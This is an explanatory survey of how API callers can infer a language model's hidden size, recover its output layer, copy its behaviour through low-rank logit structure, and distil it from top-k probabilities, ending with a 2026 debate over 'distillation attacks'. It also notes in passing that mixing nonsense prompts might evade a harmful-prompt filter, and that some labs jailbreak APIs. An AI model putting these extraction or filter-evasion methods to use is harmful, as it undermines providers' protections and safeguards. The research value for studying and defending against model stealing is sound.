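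A model's width can inform a guess at its parameter count, because designers tend to increase width and depth together. Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA 7B, for instance, both have a width of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues therefore suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo had around 7 billion active parameters, since any other number would make the model unusually narrow or wide for its size, and such models often perform worse. This estimate depends on their guess that the width is 4,096. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,608 would have about 8.2 billion parameters.

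The formula does not hold for mixture-of-experts models, which have several versions of the feed-forward block, called experts, in each layer and send each token through only a few of them. If each layer has eight experts of the usual size and uses two per token, it has $4d^2 + 64d^2 = 68d^2$ parameters, of which $20d^2$ are active for any one token. With 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the total is about 36.5 billion parameters, with 10.7 billion active, compared with 6.4 billion for the standard model. Both models would show the same drop at 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues therefore limit their estimate to active parameters, but even the active count depends on how many experts the model uses per token and how large they are.

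### Recovering the output layer up to a linear transformation

Singular value decomposition also produces a matrix whose columns span the same space as the columns of $W$. Like $W$, this matrix has one row per token and $d$ columns, but it equals $WG$, where $G$ is a $d \times d$ matrix that the caller doesn't know.

More prompts would not reveal $G$. For any invertible $G$,

$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

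so a model with output layer $WG$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}h$ produces exactly the same logits as the original. In the toy model, the caller could double the first column of $W$ and halve the first entry of every hidden vector. The hidden vector for prompt C would change from (2, 1) to (1, 1), but the logits would still be 3, 1, −1 and −3.

The unknown matrix has $d^2$ entries. For a model with width 4,096 and vocabulary 100,000, that is about 17 million numbers, or 4% of the 410 million in the output layer. To measure the accuracy of their recovered matrices, Carlini and colleagues first found the $G$ that brought each one closest to the real output layer. The typical error per entry was then between 0.00003 and 0.0006 for the open models, and between 0.0005 and 0.0007 for ada and babbage. A randomly initialized matrix would have an error of about 0.02.

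Normalization can narrow down $G$ further because it gives all hidden vectors nearly the same length, so they lie close to the surface of a sphere. The output layer stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in higher dimensions. A caller who finds the ellipsoid's shape knows how strongly the output layer stretches each direction. This leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown, because neither changes a sphere. Carlini and colleagues proved that no method can resolve this ambiguity from the outputs of a standard transformer. They also showed that the ellipsoid method works on a very small Pythia model.

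Finlayson and colleagues tested a more robust version on a model with 1 million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. Its estimates closely matched the true values, although it slightly underestimated the stretching. The method quickly becomes impractical for larger models because determining an ellipsoid in $d$ dimensions takes $d(d+3)/2$ points, which is 5 in two dimensions and 8,394,752 in 4,096. At OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the researchers estimated that the queries would cost $1,056 for babbage-002 and $150,699 for gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming the upper limit of 4,650 dimensions.

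Computing time is a greater obstacle than price. The time needed to fit the ellipsoid grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, so doubling the dimension multiplies the time by 64. Extrapolating from small cases on 64 processors, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the fit would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, though they could not rule out a faster method.

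Carlini and colleagues also suggest that coarse rounding of the weights could make it possible to recover $G$. A weight stored in 4 or 8 bits can take only a few values, and few choices of $G$ would turn the recovered matrix into one containing only those values. Finding the right $G$ is very hard in general, though it might be feasible in particular cases. The provider would also have to round the output layer, and according to Finlayson and colleagues, providers generally leave that layer at full precision.

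An output layer is of little use without the rest of the network, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of recovering one. But it can show which tokens a model is unable to write at temperature zero. Suppose the toy model had a fifth token, "blue", with the row (0, 0). Its logit would always be 0. The other four logits always add up to 0, so unless they are all 0, at least one is higher, and "blue" can never be the most likely token. The same is true of any token whose row lies inside the shape formed by the rows of the others. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a caller can find such tokens without knowing $G$, because multiplying by $G$ does not move a row from the inside of this shape to the outside.

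### Cheaper distributions after the first few thousand

A caller who has collected enough distributions to span a model's output space can calculate most of any later distribution instead of reading it. Suppose the caller has complete lists for prompts A and B of the toy model and sends a new prompt, D. The API returns −0.145 for "hot", −4.145 for "cold" and −2.145 for "ready". The centred list for D must be $x$ times the list for A plus $y$ times the list for B, and the gaps between tokens determine $x$ and $y$:

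| Gap | In A | In B | In D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot − cold | 0 | 2 | 4 | $y = 2$ |
| hot − ready | 2 | 0 | 2 | $x = 1$ |
| hot − good | 2 | 2 | $2x + 2y$ | 6 |

"Good" must therefore be 6 below "hot", at −6.145. With only one token missing, the caller could have found the same number by subtracting the other probabilities from 1. The method in the table would still work with 96,000 tokens missing, when subtraction would not.

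In general, $d + 1$ log-probabilities give the $d$ gaps needed to calculate the rest, so the number of calls depends on the hidden dimension $d$ instead of the vocabulary size $v$. At four tokens per call, a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 requires about 1,024 calls for each new distribution, compared with 25,000 for reading all 100,000 tokens. The reduction matters even more when the API returns only text. The simple search then takes 27 calls per logit, so the total falls from 2.7 million calls per distribution to about 111,000.

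The preparation requires 4,096 complete distributions, which take about 102 million calls. It is worthwhile only for callers who need many more distributions than the model has dimensions. For example, collecting 2.33 million distributions from a closed model to train a prompt inverter would take about 2.5 billion calls instead of 58 billion. The basis is the same for all callers, so several could share it, but it remains valid only until the provider changes the output layer.

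### Low rank across whole sequences

The output layer limits the variety of next-token distributions, but it does not obviously limit the variety of distributions over longer texts. Suppose a caller appends the same continuation, such as "and the bread is", to many different prompts and records the logits that follow each one. These lists of logits fit in $d$ dimensions, as do the lists for any other continuation, but a prompt could affect the logits after each continuation in unrelated ways. If the caller joined the lists for 1,000 continuations into one long list per prompt, the joined lists could need up to $1{,}000d$ dimensions.

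Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that real models need far fewer. They built tables with one row for each prompt and one column for each pair of continuation and possible next token. The largest had about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, with 50 possible next tokens for each continuation. They tested five open models, one of which, Mamba, is not a transformer.

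The singular values of these tables shrink gradually, without the sharp drop that marks the hidden dimension. In OLMo-7B, the $i$th value was roughly proportional to $i^{-0.536}$. If the decay exponent (here 0.536) is above one half, a table of fixed rank can approximate the data to a given accuracy no matter how many prompts and continuations the caller adds. If it is below one half, the required rank grows with the table. The exponent was slightly above one half for most of the trained models but only 0.374 for an untrained OLMo-1B, so models seem to acquire the faster decay during training.

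A caller can therefore imitate a model's response to one prompt by mixing its responses to others. Golowich and colleagues made nonsense prompts by shuffling tokens and found weights that expressed a target prompt as a mixture of them. They then generated continuations of the target from the weighted logits of the nonsense prompts. Across 250 continuations of 15 tokens each, the resulting distributions were closer to the real model's than those of an earlier training checkpoint were. This method might let someone get around a filter that blocks harmful prompts, but in the experiment, finding the weights required sending the target prompt itself, followed by nonsense. A weaker model might be able to supply the weights instead, but Golowich and colleagues did not test this.

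*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) turns the pattern into a method for copying a model's behaviour. The method chooses a set of basis prompts, represents any other text as a mixture of them, and compares the mixture's predictions with the real model's on sampled continuations. If a continuation exposes an error, the method adds it to a list of tests and starts again. Each added test reveals a direction that the earlier ones missed, and a low-rank model has few directions, so the process soon ends. Golowich and colleagues proved that the number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text.

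The proof assumes that the caller can submit any sequence and receive the log-probability of every possible next token. Golowich and colleagues describe this access as common, but a top-k list provides much less, so a caller with only that list would have to reconstruct each distribution through logit bias. Random samples of a model's text would not be enough for a general guarantee, because even a model of rank two can encode the noisy parity problem, which researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm can learn from samples.

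The proof also requires the approximation error to fall as a high power of the rank. In OLMo 2 1B, the error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it would take about 1,000 times the rank. The guarantee therefore does not yet cover real models. However, a simplified version of the method produced a readable rank-4,000 copy of TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. The copy wrote about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

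Even a perfect copy of this kind would not contain the original model's weights. It reproduces the probabilities with its own table of basis prompts rather than the original's layers. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the output layer, because the earlier layers are nonlinear and the algebra of $z = Wh$ no longer applies. The ellipsoid method of 2025 recovers more detail about the normalization and the output layer, but not the weights of any earlier layer.

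## Training a smaller model on top-k probabilities

A caller who cannot recover a model's weights can still use its outputs to train a different model to produce similar probabilities. This is called distillation, and the original model is the teacher and the new one the student. Companies also distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and they can read every logit of the teacher. An API caller may have only a top-k list, and the missing tokens affect what the student learns.

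### Soft labels and temperature

A language model normally learns from text in which each position has one correct answer, the token that came next. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) instead trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible answers, a target called a soft label. In their example, an image classifier gives a photo of a BMW a very small probability of showing a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of showing a carrot. The soft label therefore contains information about which things look alike that is missing from the plain label "BMW".

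If $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the student's, the loss at one position is

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

The loss is lowest when the two distributions are equal. Each training step pushes the student's logits up or down in proportion to $p_i - q_i$.

This works less well when the teacher is very confident. If it gives one wrong answer a probability of $10^{-6}$ and another $10^{-9}$, the thousandfold difference has almost no effect on the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised the temperature of both models during training and set the student's back to 1 afterwards. When they knew the correct answer $c$, they added a second term with a small weight $\lambda$:

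$$L = -T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)} - \lambda \log q_c$$

The superscript marks probabilities at temperature $T$. The factor $T^2$ keeps the two terms in balance, because a higher temperature scales the first term's gradients by roughly $1/T^2$. At very high temperatures, the student in effect learns the teacher's centred logits. Very small students did best at moderate temperatures, perhaps because they lacked the capacity to also model the least likely answers.

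In a test on handwritten digits by Hinton and colleagues, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained on the large network's soft labels, which are the probabilities it gave to each digit. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected a single constant that made it predict "3" too rarely, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for other digits.

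### Why a distribution teaches more than one sampled word

Suppose an untrained student gives each of the five soup tokens a probability of 0.2. The table compares the push on each logit from the teacher's soft label with the push from one word that the teacher happened to write, "hot":

| Token | Teacher | Student | Push from soft label | Push from "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.636 | 0.2 | +0.436 | +0.8 |
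| cold | 0.234 | 0.2 | +0.034 | −0.2 |
| ready | 0.086 | 0.2 | −0.114 | −0.2 |
| good | 0.032 | 0.2 | −0.168 | −0.2 |
| blue | 0.012 | 0.2 | −0.188 | −0.2 |

Training on the sampled word pushes "cold" down as much as "blue", although the teacher assigns "cold" twenty times the probability. If the teacher completed the same prompt many times, these pushes would average out to the values in the soft-label column, but most contexts in a training set occur only once.

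Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, worked out how much difference this makes in the worst case. Their student learns a separate distribution for each of $S$ inputs, with $A$ possible answers, from $n$ examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its error shrinks as follows:

| What the student sees for each example | Error |
|---|---|
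| One sampled answer | $\sqrt{SA/n}$ |
| The sampled answer and its probability | $SA/n$ |
| The full distribution | $S/n$ |

The formula in the last row is the only one that does not depend on the number of answers, which matters when $A$ is a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Real student models need far fewer examples than these formulas suggest because they generalize from one context to another.

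The middle row corresponds to an API that returns the log-probability of each generated token and no alternatives. Zhao and Zhu proved that the obvious way to use this number, weighting each sampled token's loss by its probability, teaches the wrong distribution. Likely tokens count twice, because they appear more often and get more weight, so the student learns probabilities proportional to the squares of the teacher's. In the soup example, "hot" would rise from 64% to 86%. A loss based on squared differences between log-probabilities avoids this problem.

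### Forward and reverse KL divergence

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The forward version averages over the teacher's probabilities and the reverse version over the student's:

$$\text{forward} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The forward version differs from Hinton's loss (at temperature 1) only by the teacher's entropy, a measure of how spread out its distribution is. This entropy doesn't depend on the student, so both losses give the same training steps.

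The two directions penalize different mistakes. Suppose the teacher gives "hot" and "cold" 0.495 each and "blue" 0.01. A narrow student puts 0.98 on "hot" and 0.01 on each of the others, while a broad student gives all three one third:

| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL favours the broad student because it heavily penalizes the narrow student for missing "cold", which the teacher often writes. Reverse KL favours the narrow student because it penalizes the broad student for often writing "blue", which the teacher almost never writes.

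The choice between forward and reverse KL matters mainly when the student is too small to copy the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, proved that a student fully trained with forward KL has more entropy than the teacher, and that the difference equals the divergence remaining between them. Reverse KL usually makes the student less varied than the teacher. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, found that forward KL worked much better for training on ordinary web text. Their student's loss on the text was 2.75 with forward KL, 3.37 with reverse KL and 2.81 with no teacher.

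### What truncation does to the target

In the mathematics model that Nie and colleagues measured, tokens outside the top 20 held an average of 0.176 of the probability. The simplest way to turn a top-20 list into a training target is to renormalize it, dividing each probability by the list's total, here 0.824, so that the targets sum to 1. A token with a probability of 0.50 then gets a target of 0.61, and every token off the list gets zero. The student becomes overconfident about the listed tokens and learns never to write the others.

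Leaving the list as it is doesn't help. Anshumann and colleagues showed that forward KL over the listed tokens then pushes each logit in proportion to

$$p_i - q_i \sum_{j \in \text{top-}k} p_j$$

The push stops when $q_i$ equals $p_i$ divided by the sum, which is again 0.61 for the token at 0.50.

Other developers also renormalize the student's probabilities over the same tokens. Training then no longer pushes the probabilities of unlisted tokens towards zero, but it gives the student no target for them. With a top-2 list for the soup, the renormalized teacher gives "hot" 0.731 and "cold" 0.269. A student that gives "hot" 0.366, "cold" 0.134 and "blue" 0.5 has the same ratio between the listed tokens, so its loss is zero even though it would say "blue" half the time.

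Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, proved that this loss never corrects the student's total tail probability when the list contains the teacher's most probable tokens. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on top-256 lists from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The tokens outside the list held 2.2% of the teacher's probability. After training, they held 7.8% of the student's, compared with 4.7% for a student trained on full distributions. Adding the usual loss on the actual next token lowered the top-256 student's figure to 5.4%.

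Raising the temperature moves probability into the tail, so truncation discards more of it. In the soup example, the hidden tail grows from 13% at temperature 1 to 31% at temperature 2. A caller with only the top-2 list at temperature 1 cannot calculate the 31%, because it depends on how the tail is divided among the hidden tokens.

### Ways to handle the tail

The table shows four targets for the soup. The first three use a top-2 list, and the last comes from ten words drawn at random from the teacher's distribution:

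| Token | Teacher | Renormalized | One bucket | Spread evenly | Ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.636 | 0.731 | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.6 |
| cold | 0.234 | 0.269 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.3 |
| ready | 0.086 | 0 | shared | 0.043 | 0.1 |
| good | 0.032 | 0 | shared | 0.043 | 0 |
| blue | 0.012 | 0 | shared | 0.043 | 0 |

With one bucket, the student has to give the three unlisted tokens a total probability of 0.130, but any split among them is allowed. Sampling gives a rough target at each position, but the average over many positions is correct for every token, including the unlikely ones.

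Anshumann and colleagues compared these methods by training students with 300 million parameters on a teacher with 3 billion. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right:

| Target | Tokens kept | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word of the text, no teacher | – | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top-k list alone | 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top-k list alone | 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
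| Top-k list alone | 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Tail spread evenly | 50 | 2.85 | 0.4% |
| Tail in one bucket | 50 | 2.77 | 0.4% |
| Tail given to the actual next word | 50 | 2.76 | 1.3% |
| Sampling | 12 | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| Full distribution | all | 2.75 | 0.7% |

A student trained on the teacher's top 12 tokens did worse than one trained without a teacher. Spreading the remaining probability evenly over the other tokens fixed the calibration but raised the loss, since it gives thousands of absurd continuations the same probability as plausible ones. Sampling tokens from the teacher's distribution matched training on the full distribution, with 12 distinct tokens per position. Its gradients were within 4 degrees of the full-distribution gradients, while those from a top-12 list were 58 degrees off. The result also held for a 3-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher, where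 the loss was 2.35 with sampling, 2.34 with full distributions and 2.50 with top-12 lists.

Sampling also greatly reduces storage. Anshumann and colleagues estimate that full distributions over Llama 3's vocabulary would take 128 petabytes for a trillion tokens of text. Their format uses three bytes per sampled token, so storing 12 sampled tokens per position would take about 36 terabytes for the same text.

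A caller with normalized log-probabilities can group the unlisted tokens into one bucket without extra queries, because the bucket's probability is one minus the sum of the listed probabilities. Sampling is harder through an API. Anshumann and colleagues drew 50 samples at each position, whereas a generated answer provides only one.

### Distillation at Google and in 2026 research

Google trained all of its Gemma 3 models by distillation, on between 2 and 14 trillion tokens each. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers sampled 256 tokens per position from a vocabulary of 262,000, in proportion to the teacher's probabilities. They set the probabilities of the other tokens to zero and renormalized. This description suggests that they kept the teacher's probabilities for the sampled tokens instead of counting how often each was drawn. If so, the targets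 for those tokens were still slightly too high. The bias would be small wherever 256 draws cover most of the distribution. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pre-training method.

Researchers still commonly use plain top-k lists. Khanbayov and Kurban found recent work using $k$ between 10 and 128. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the computer running the teacher sends the one training the student only the top-k tokens and their log-probabilities for each position, instead of about 150,000 logits. The paper argues that this loses almost nothing because the teacher's distribution is concentrated.

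Dropping a small tail of the distribution sometimes does little harm to the student. In experiments on fixed text, Khanbayov and Kurban found that the choice of models mattered more than the length of the list. Changing the teacher and student changed the final divergence by a factor of up to 1.9, while going from 64 to 1,024 tokens changed it by a factor of 1.13. For two pairs of Qwen3 models, students trained on top-1,024 lists were slightly better than those trained on full distributions. But the tool-calling failure that Shen and colleagues found shows that dropping the tail can do harm even when it is small.

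A developer who has the teacher's weights can avoid truncation by storing the hidden vector at each position and multiplying it by the output layer during training. DeepSeek did this for its V4 model, according to Khanbayov and Kurban. For Qwen3-8B, the hidden vector takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 303,872 for all the logits and 1,536 for a top-256 list.

### How much a top-k list leaves undetermined

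Nie and colleagues asked how far apart two teachers' distributions could be and still produce the same top-k list. They measured this distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' token probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no tokens in common.

If the API returns normalized log-probabilities, the largest possible distance is normally the hidden tail mass. In the soup example, one teacher could assign the whole 0.130 to "good" and another could assign it to "blue". Their other probabilities are identical, so the distance between them is 0.130.

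If the API returns only relative scores, such as raw logits, Nie and colleagues proved that the largest distance equals the upper limit on the tail, which was 0.447 for the soup. Let $\tau$ be the lowest logit on the list, $Z$ the sum of $e^{z_i}$ over the listed tokens and $v$ the size of the vocabulary. The general formula is

$$U_k = \frac{(v-k)\,e^{\tau}}{Z + (v-k)\,e^{\tau}}$$

A large vocabulary makes this number large, because the limit allows every hidden token to be as likely as the last one on the list. If the twentieth token has one ten-thousandth of the listed tokens' combined weight, 151,916 hidden tokens at the same level would have about 15 times the list's combined weight. In the mathematics model, lengthening the list from 20 tokens to 100 lowered the average $U_k$ only from 0.908 to 0.809.

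Knowing the model the teacher was fine-tuned from can narrow the range. If fine-tuning had raised no hidden logit by more than 1, the top-20 figure would fall from 0.908 to 0.492. But here fine-tuning raised some logits by more than 5 at 21% of positions.

These limits apply to each position separately, however the teacher computes its logits. A caller who knows the output layer can recover the whole distribution from $d + 1$ log-probabilities. Khanbayov and Kurban confirmed this on seven open models, but every top-k study they examined used lists 14 to 500 times too short for this. A student that matches the probabilities also may not acquire the teacher's abilities, which Nie and colleagues measured separately.

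### When teacher and student use different tokens

All of these losses compare the teacher's and student's probabilities token by token, so both models need the same vocabulary. Models from different companies usually split text differently. Suppose the student has a single token for "microwave" while the teacher splits it into "micro" and "wave". The teacher's probability for "micro" also covers "microscope" and "microphone". To get a probability for "microwave", the caller has to multiply the probability of "micro" by the probability of "wave" at the next position, where "wave" may not be in the top-k list.

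*A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation* (2023) describes a rough way to use OpenAI's top-5 lists when the teacher and student have different vocabularies. The researchers first aligned the two models' tokenizations of each text, then dropped any teacher token without an exact match in the student's vocabulary and renormalized the remaining probabilities. Where the student's next token had no match on the list, they gave it a probability of 1, which turned the soft label back into an ordinary one. The probabilities did not improve the student on one dataset, and on another they helped only when it trained on several generated answers per input.

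Mismatched vocabularies are a much smaller problem when the teacher and student come from the same model family. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) used a Gemma 3 teacher with 64 more output slots than its student, and almost all of the extra slots were unused. Renormalizing over the 262,144 tokens the two models shared was enough to handle the difference.

### Scoring text that the student wrote

In the methods described so far, the student learns from existing text or from the teacher's answers, which is called off-policy distillation. When the student later writes on its own, it may make a mistake early in an answer and have to continue from text unlike any in its training data. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers during training and the teacher scores them, so the student gets corrections on the kind of text it produces itself.

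The most common version, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), uses only the token that the student wrote at each position. The training signal is the teacher's log-probability for that token minus the student's:

$$A = \log p_i - \log q_i$$

If the student writes "blue", which it gave a probability of 0.2, the signal is −4.45 + 1.61 = −2.84, and training makes "blue" less likely. On average, this gives the same training step as reverse KL over the whole vocabulary. But an estimate from a single token is noisy, and *KL for a KL* (2026) notes that the noise can make training unstable.

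Top-k lists reduce the noise but bring back the problem of the tail, the tokens outside the list. Without renormalization, reverse KL over the listed tokens rewards the student for putting probability outside the list. *ResOPD* (2026) shows that when the list holds nearly all of the teacher's probability, the student minimizes this loss by putting about 63% of its own probability in the tail. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) therefore recommends renormalizing both distributions. Khanbayov and Kurban agree that this removes the reward, but when the teacher chooses the list, the loss still doesn't penalize the student for probability in the tail. In their on-policy test, top-100 lists did little harm where the teacher was fairly certain. At the less certain half of positions, the student's final divergence from the teacher was 4.03, compared with 0.59 for full distributions. *Reward-Gated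 On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps the tail as one bucket, which at least gives the student a target for the tail's total probability.

On-policy distillation also needs prompt log-probabilities, which are the teacher's scores for text that the caller supplies, in this case the student's answer. They let the caller score a whole answer in one request. Without them, the caller would need one request per token, or 50 million requests for 100,000 answers of 500 tokens, and would get no exact score for the many unlikely tokens that a student writes early in training.

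Even prompt log-probabilities may not be enough if the student's probabilities determine which tokens the teacher must score. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), the teacher scores the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability at each position. The teacher's own top 16 may leave out several of them, so the caller needs either a way to request scores for specific tokens or its own copy of the teacher.

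## How much ability passes through probabilities and how much through text

A student model can match its teacher's probabilities closely and still be unable to do what the teacher does. Nie and colleagues gave several students different kinds of access to the same teacher and measured how much of its skill each acquired. Students trained on the teacher's written solutions acquired far more than those trained only on its probabilities.

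### One teacher, several kinds of access

The teacher was Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned it on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Its accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 4.0% to 44.6%. Each student started from the same base model, without the mathematics training, and its score was the share of the teacher's improvement that it recovered:

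$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{teacher's accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}$$

A student with an accuracy of 24.3%, for example, would have recovered half of the 40.6-point gain. The table gives averages over three runs. The KL divergence column shows how far each student's predictions on Wikipedia text were from the teacher's:

| What the student learned from | Training text | KL divergence | Accuracy | Share recovered |
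|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Wikipedia | 1.037 | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Top-k lists, simple loss | Wikipedia | 1.183 | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Top-k lists, loss that also uses rankings | Wikipedia | 0.414 | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| Full logits | Wikipedia | 0.032 | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Top-k lists | Mathematics questions | 0.016 | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Full logits | Mathematics questions | 0.010 | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| Teacher's solutions | Mathematics | 0.48 | 43.0% | 96.1% |
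| Teacher's solutions and logits | Mathematics and Wikipedia | 0.39 | 45.7% | 102.6% |

Among the students trained on mathematics, the one given top-k lists recovered 12% of the gain, the one given full logits 56%, and the one given solutions 96%. The top-k result was barely better than the 8% recovered by a student trained on Wikipedia without a teacher. Training the full-logit student on mathematics questions instead of Wikipedia raised its recovery by 41 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, replacing full distributions with top-k lists lowered recovery by 45 points.

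Text access worked best and took the fewest requests. The student that learned from text alone needed only 2,000 solutions, which a caller could get with 2,000 requests. The full-logit student used a full distribution for every token of every question. Reading just one such distribution from this model through a top-20 API with logit bias would take about 8,000 requests, or about 54 for a caller who had already mapped the model's output space.

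### Why matching the distribution was not enough

The students trained on probabilities received them only for the questions. In a problem that begins "A baker has 12 loaves and sells 5", the teacher's distribution after "sells" gives the likely next words in a story about a baker. The subtraction appears only when the teacher starts to write its answer, which these students never received. The student trained on solutions was shown which steps the teacher took and in what order.

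The experiment therefore doesn't compare probabilities and text on equal terms. A caller whose API returns log-probabilities for generated tokens can have the teacher solve a problem and read a top-k list for each token of the solution. Nie and colleagues regard this access as equivalent to having the teacher's text, and limit their conclusion about top-k lists to probabilities read from prompts. Their last student had both solutions and logits and did slightly better than the one with solutions alone. However, part of its training text was from Wikipedia, and the gap is not much larger than the variation between runs. It remains unclear how much a top-k list adds for a caller who already has the solution.

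KL divergence is also a poor guide to whether a student gets the right answer, because it averages over all positions, while the answer to a mathematics problem can depend on a single digit. Suppose a student matches the teacher perfectly at 99 of the 100 positions in a solution. At the other position, the teacher gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4, and the student reverses these probabilities. The average KL divergence is only 0.0008, but if both models always write their most likely token, as they did in these tests, the student writes the wrong digit.

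The divergences in the table are also weak measures of ability because Nie and colleagues measured them on Wikipedia text. The two students trained on probabilities for mathematics questions were both very close to the teacher on that text, at 0.016 and 0.010, yet one solved three times as many problems as the other. The student trained on solutions was much further away, at 0.48, but solved almost as many problems as the teacher. How a model continues an encyclopedia article is weak evidence of how well it does arithmetic, and Nie and colleagues treat the two small divergences mainly as a check that the students hadn't drifted.

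In an exception to the table's main pattern, the student trained on top-k lists with the simple loss recovered 28% of the gain from Wikipedia text, although its predictions there were further from the teacher's than those of the student without a teacher. Nie and colleagues found a partial explanation when they compared the two top-k losses using lists of 20 tokens. The student with the simple loss agreed with the teacher's most likely token 81% of the time, against 76% for the student whose loss also used rankings. The simple loss had distorted the tail of the student's distribution, but the tail doesn't affect the output when the model always writes its most likely token. The 28% result also means that top-k lists can transfer more than 12%, even in this experiment.

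### Programming, and how far the results reach

Nie and colleagues repeated the comparison with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Training on 374 examples raised the teacher's success rate from 2.0% to 29.0%. A program counted as correct only if it passed tests the model had not seen. Students trained on the teacher's top-k lists recovered 46% of this gain, those trained on its full logits recovered 44%, and those trained on the programs it wrote recovered 100%.

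The 46% and 44% correspond to accuracies of about 14.5% and 14.0%, a difference of one exercise in the 200-exercise test. Truncating the distribution thus caused no visible loss in programming, whereas in mathematics it removed most of the benefit. Nie and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on how a model encodes a skill, with mathematics relying more on seeing the steps, but they did not test this explanation. Alternatively, the teacher's probabilities on the programming prompts may have reflected more of what it had learned about the subject, because each prompt included a sample test written as a line of code.

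The very low starting scores could mean that the base model cannot do the arithmetic, or that it doesn't lay out a solution and finish with a number. Fine-tuning teaches both, and the recovered share does not distinguish between them. Two thousand solutions might be enough to teach the format to a model that already has most of the arithmetic, but far too few to teach it a new skill.

The student also had an easier task than an outsider would, because it shared the teacher's size, vocabulary and base model. When Nie and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 0.6-billion-parameter student, top-k lists no longer helped. The student's divergence from the teacher on Wikipedia text was 0.559 without a teacher, 0.512 with full logits, and 0.597 or 1.454 with top-k lists, depending on the loss. They also tried two Llama teachers, but for these and the larger Qwen3 teacher they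 measured only how well the student matched the teacher's distribution, not how well it performed tasks. The figures of 12%, 56% and 96% come from one small model learning elementary mathematics and may be quite different for a large reasoning model.

### The dispute over distillation without logits

In June and July 2026, some engineers said that distilling a model through an API that does not return logits is impossible, or at least very inefficient. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, replied that training on generated text and reasoning traces works.

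Much of the disagreement came from two meanings of "distillation". In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026), Lambert traces the word to the 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues, where it meant matching a teacher's probability distribution. It now commonly means teaching a weaker model with a stronger model's outputs, which Lambert thinks would be better described as training on synthetic data. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, describes an even wider usage that includes having a strong model judge a weaker model's answers during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

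In the narrow sense, the engineers were right that distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, because a caller who gets only text cannot calculate Hinton's loss. The claim about inefficiency also has some basis, since a full distribution contains more information about a given position than one sampled token does. But a reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, each chosen by the teacher while working on the problem. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, this information helped the student more than complete distributions over the questions did.

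The two meanings correspond roughly to two groups of users. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, contrasts authorized distillation with what it calls adversarial distillation. A company that distils its own model, or an open one whose licence permits it, can use the teacher's probabilities or internal activations. Someone who copies a model against its developer's terms often has only the outputs. A company that withholds its logits may therefore still have reason to worry about distillation in the everyday sense.

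Lambert has also objected to the phrase "distillation attacks". In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he accepts that some Chinese laboratories hack or jailbreak APIs to get more information from models, and that stopping them matters. But he worries that the phrase will also cast suspicion on distillation itself, which universities and ordinary companies depend on. Distillation is common among AI companies. According to LawAI, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

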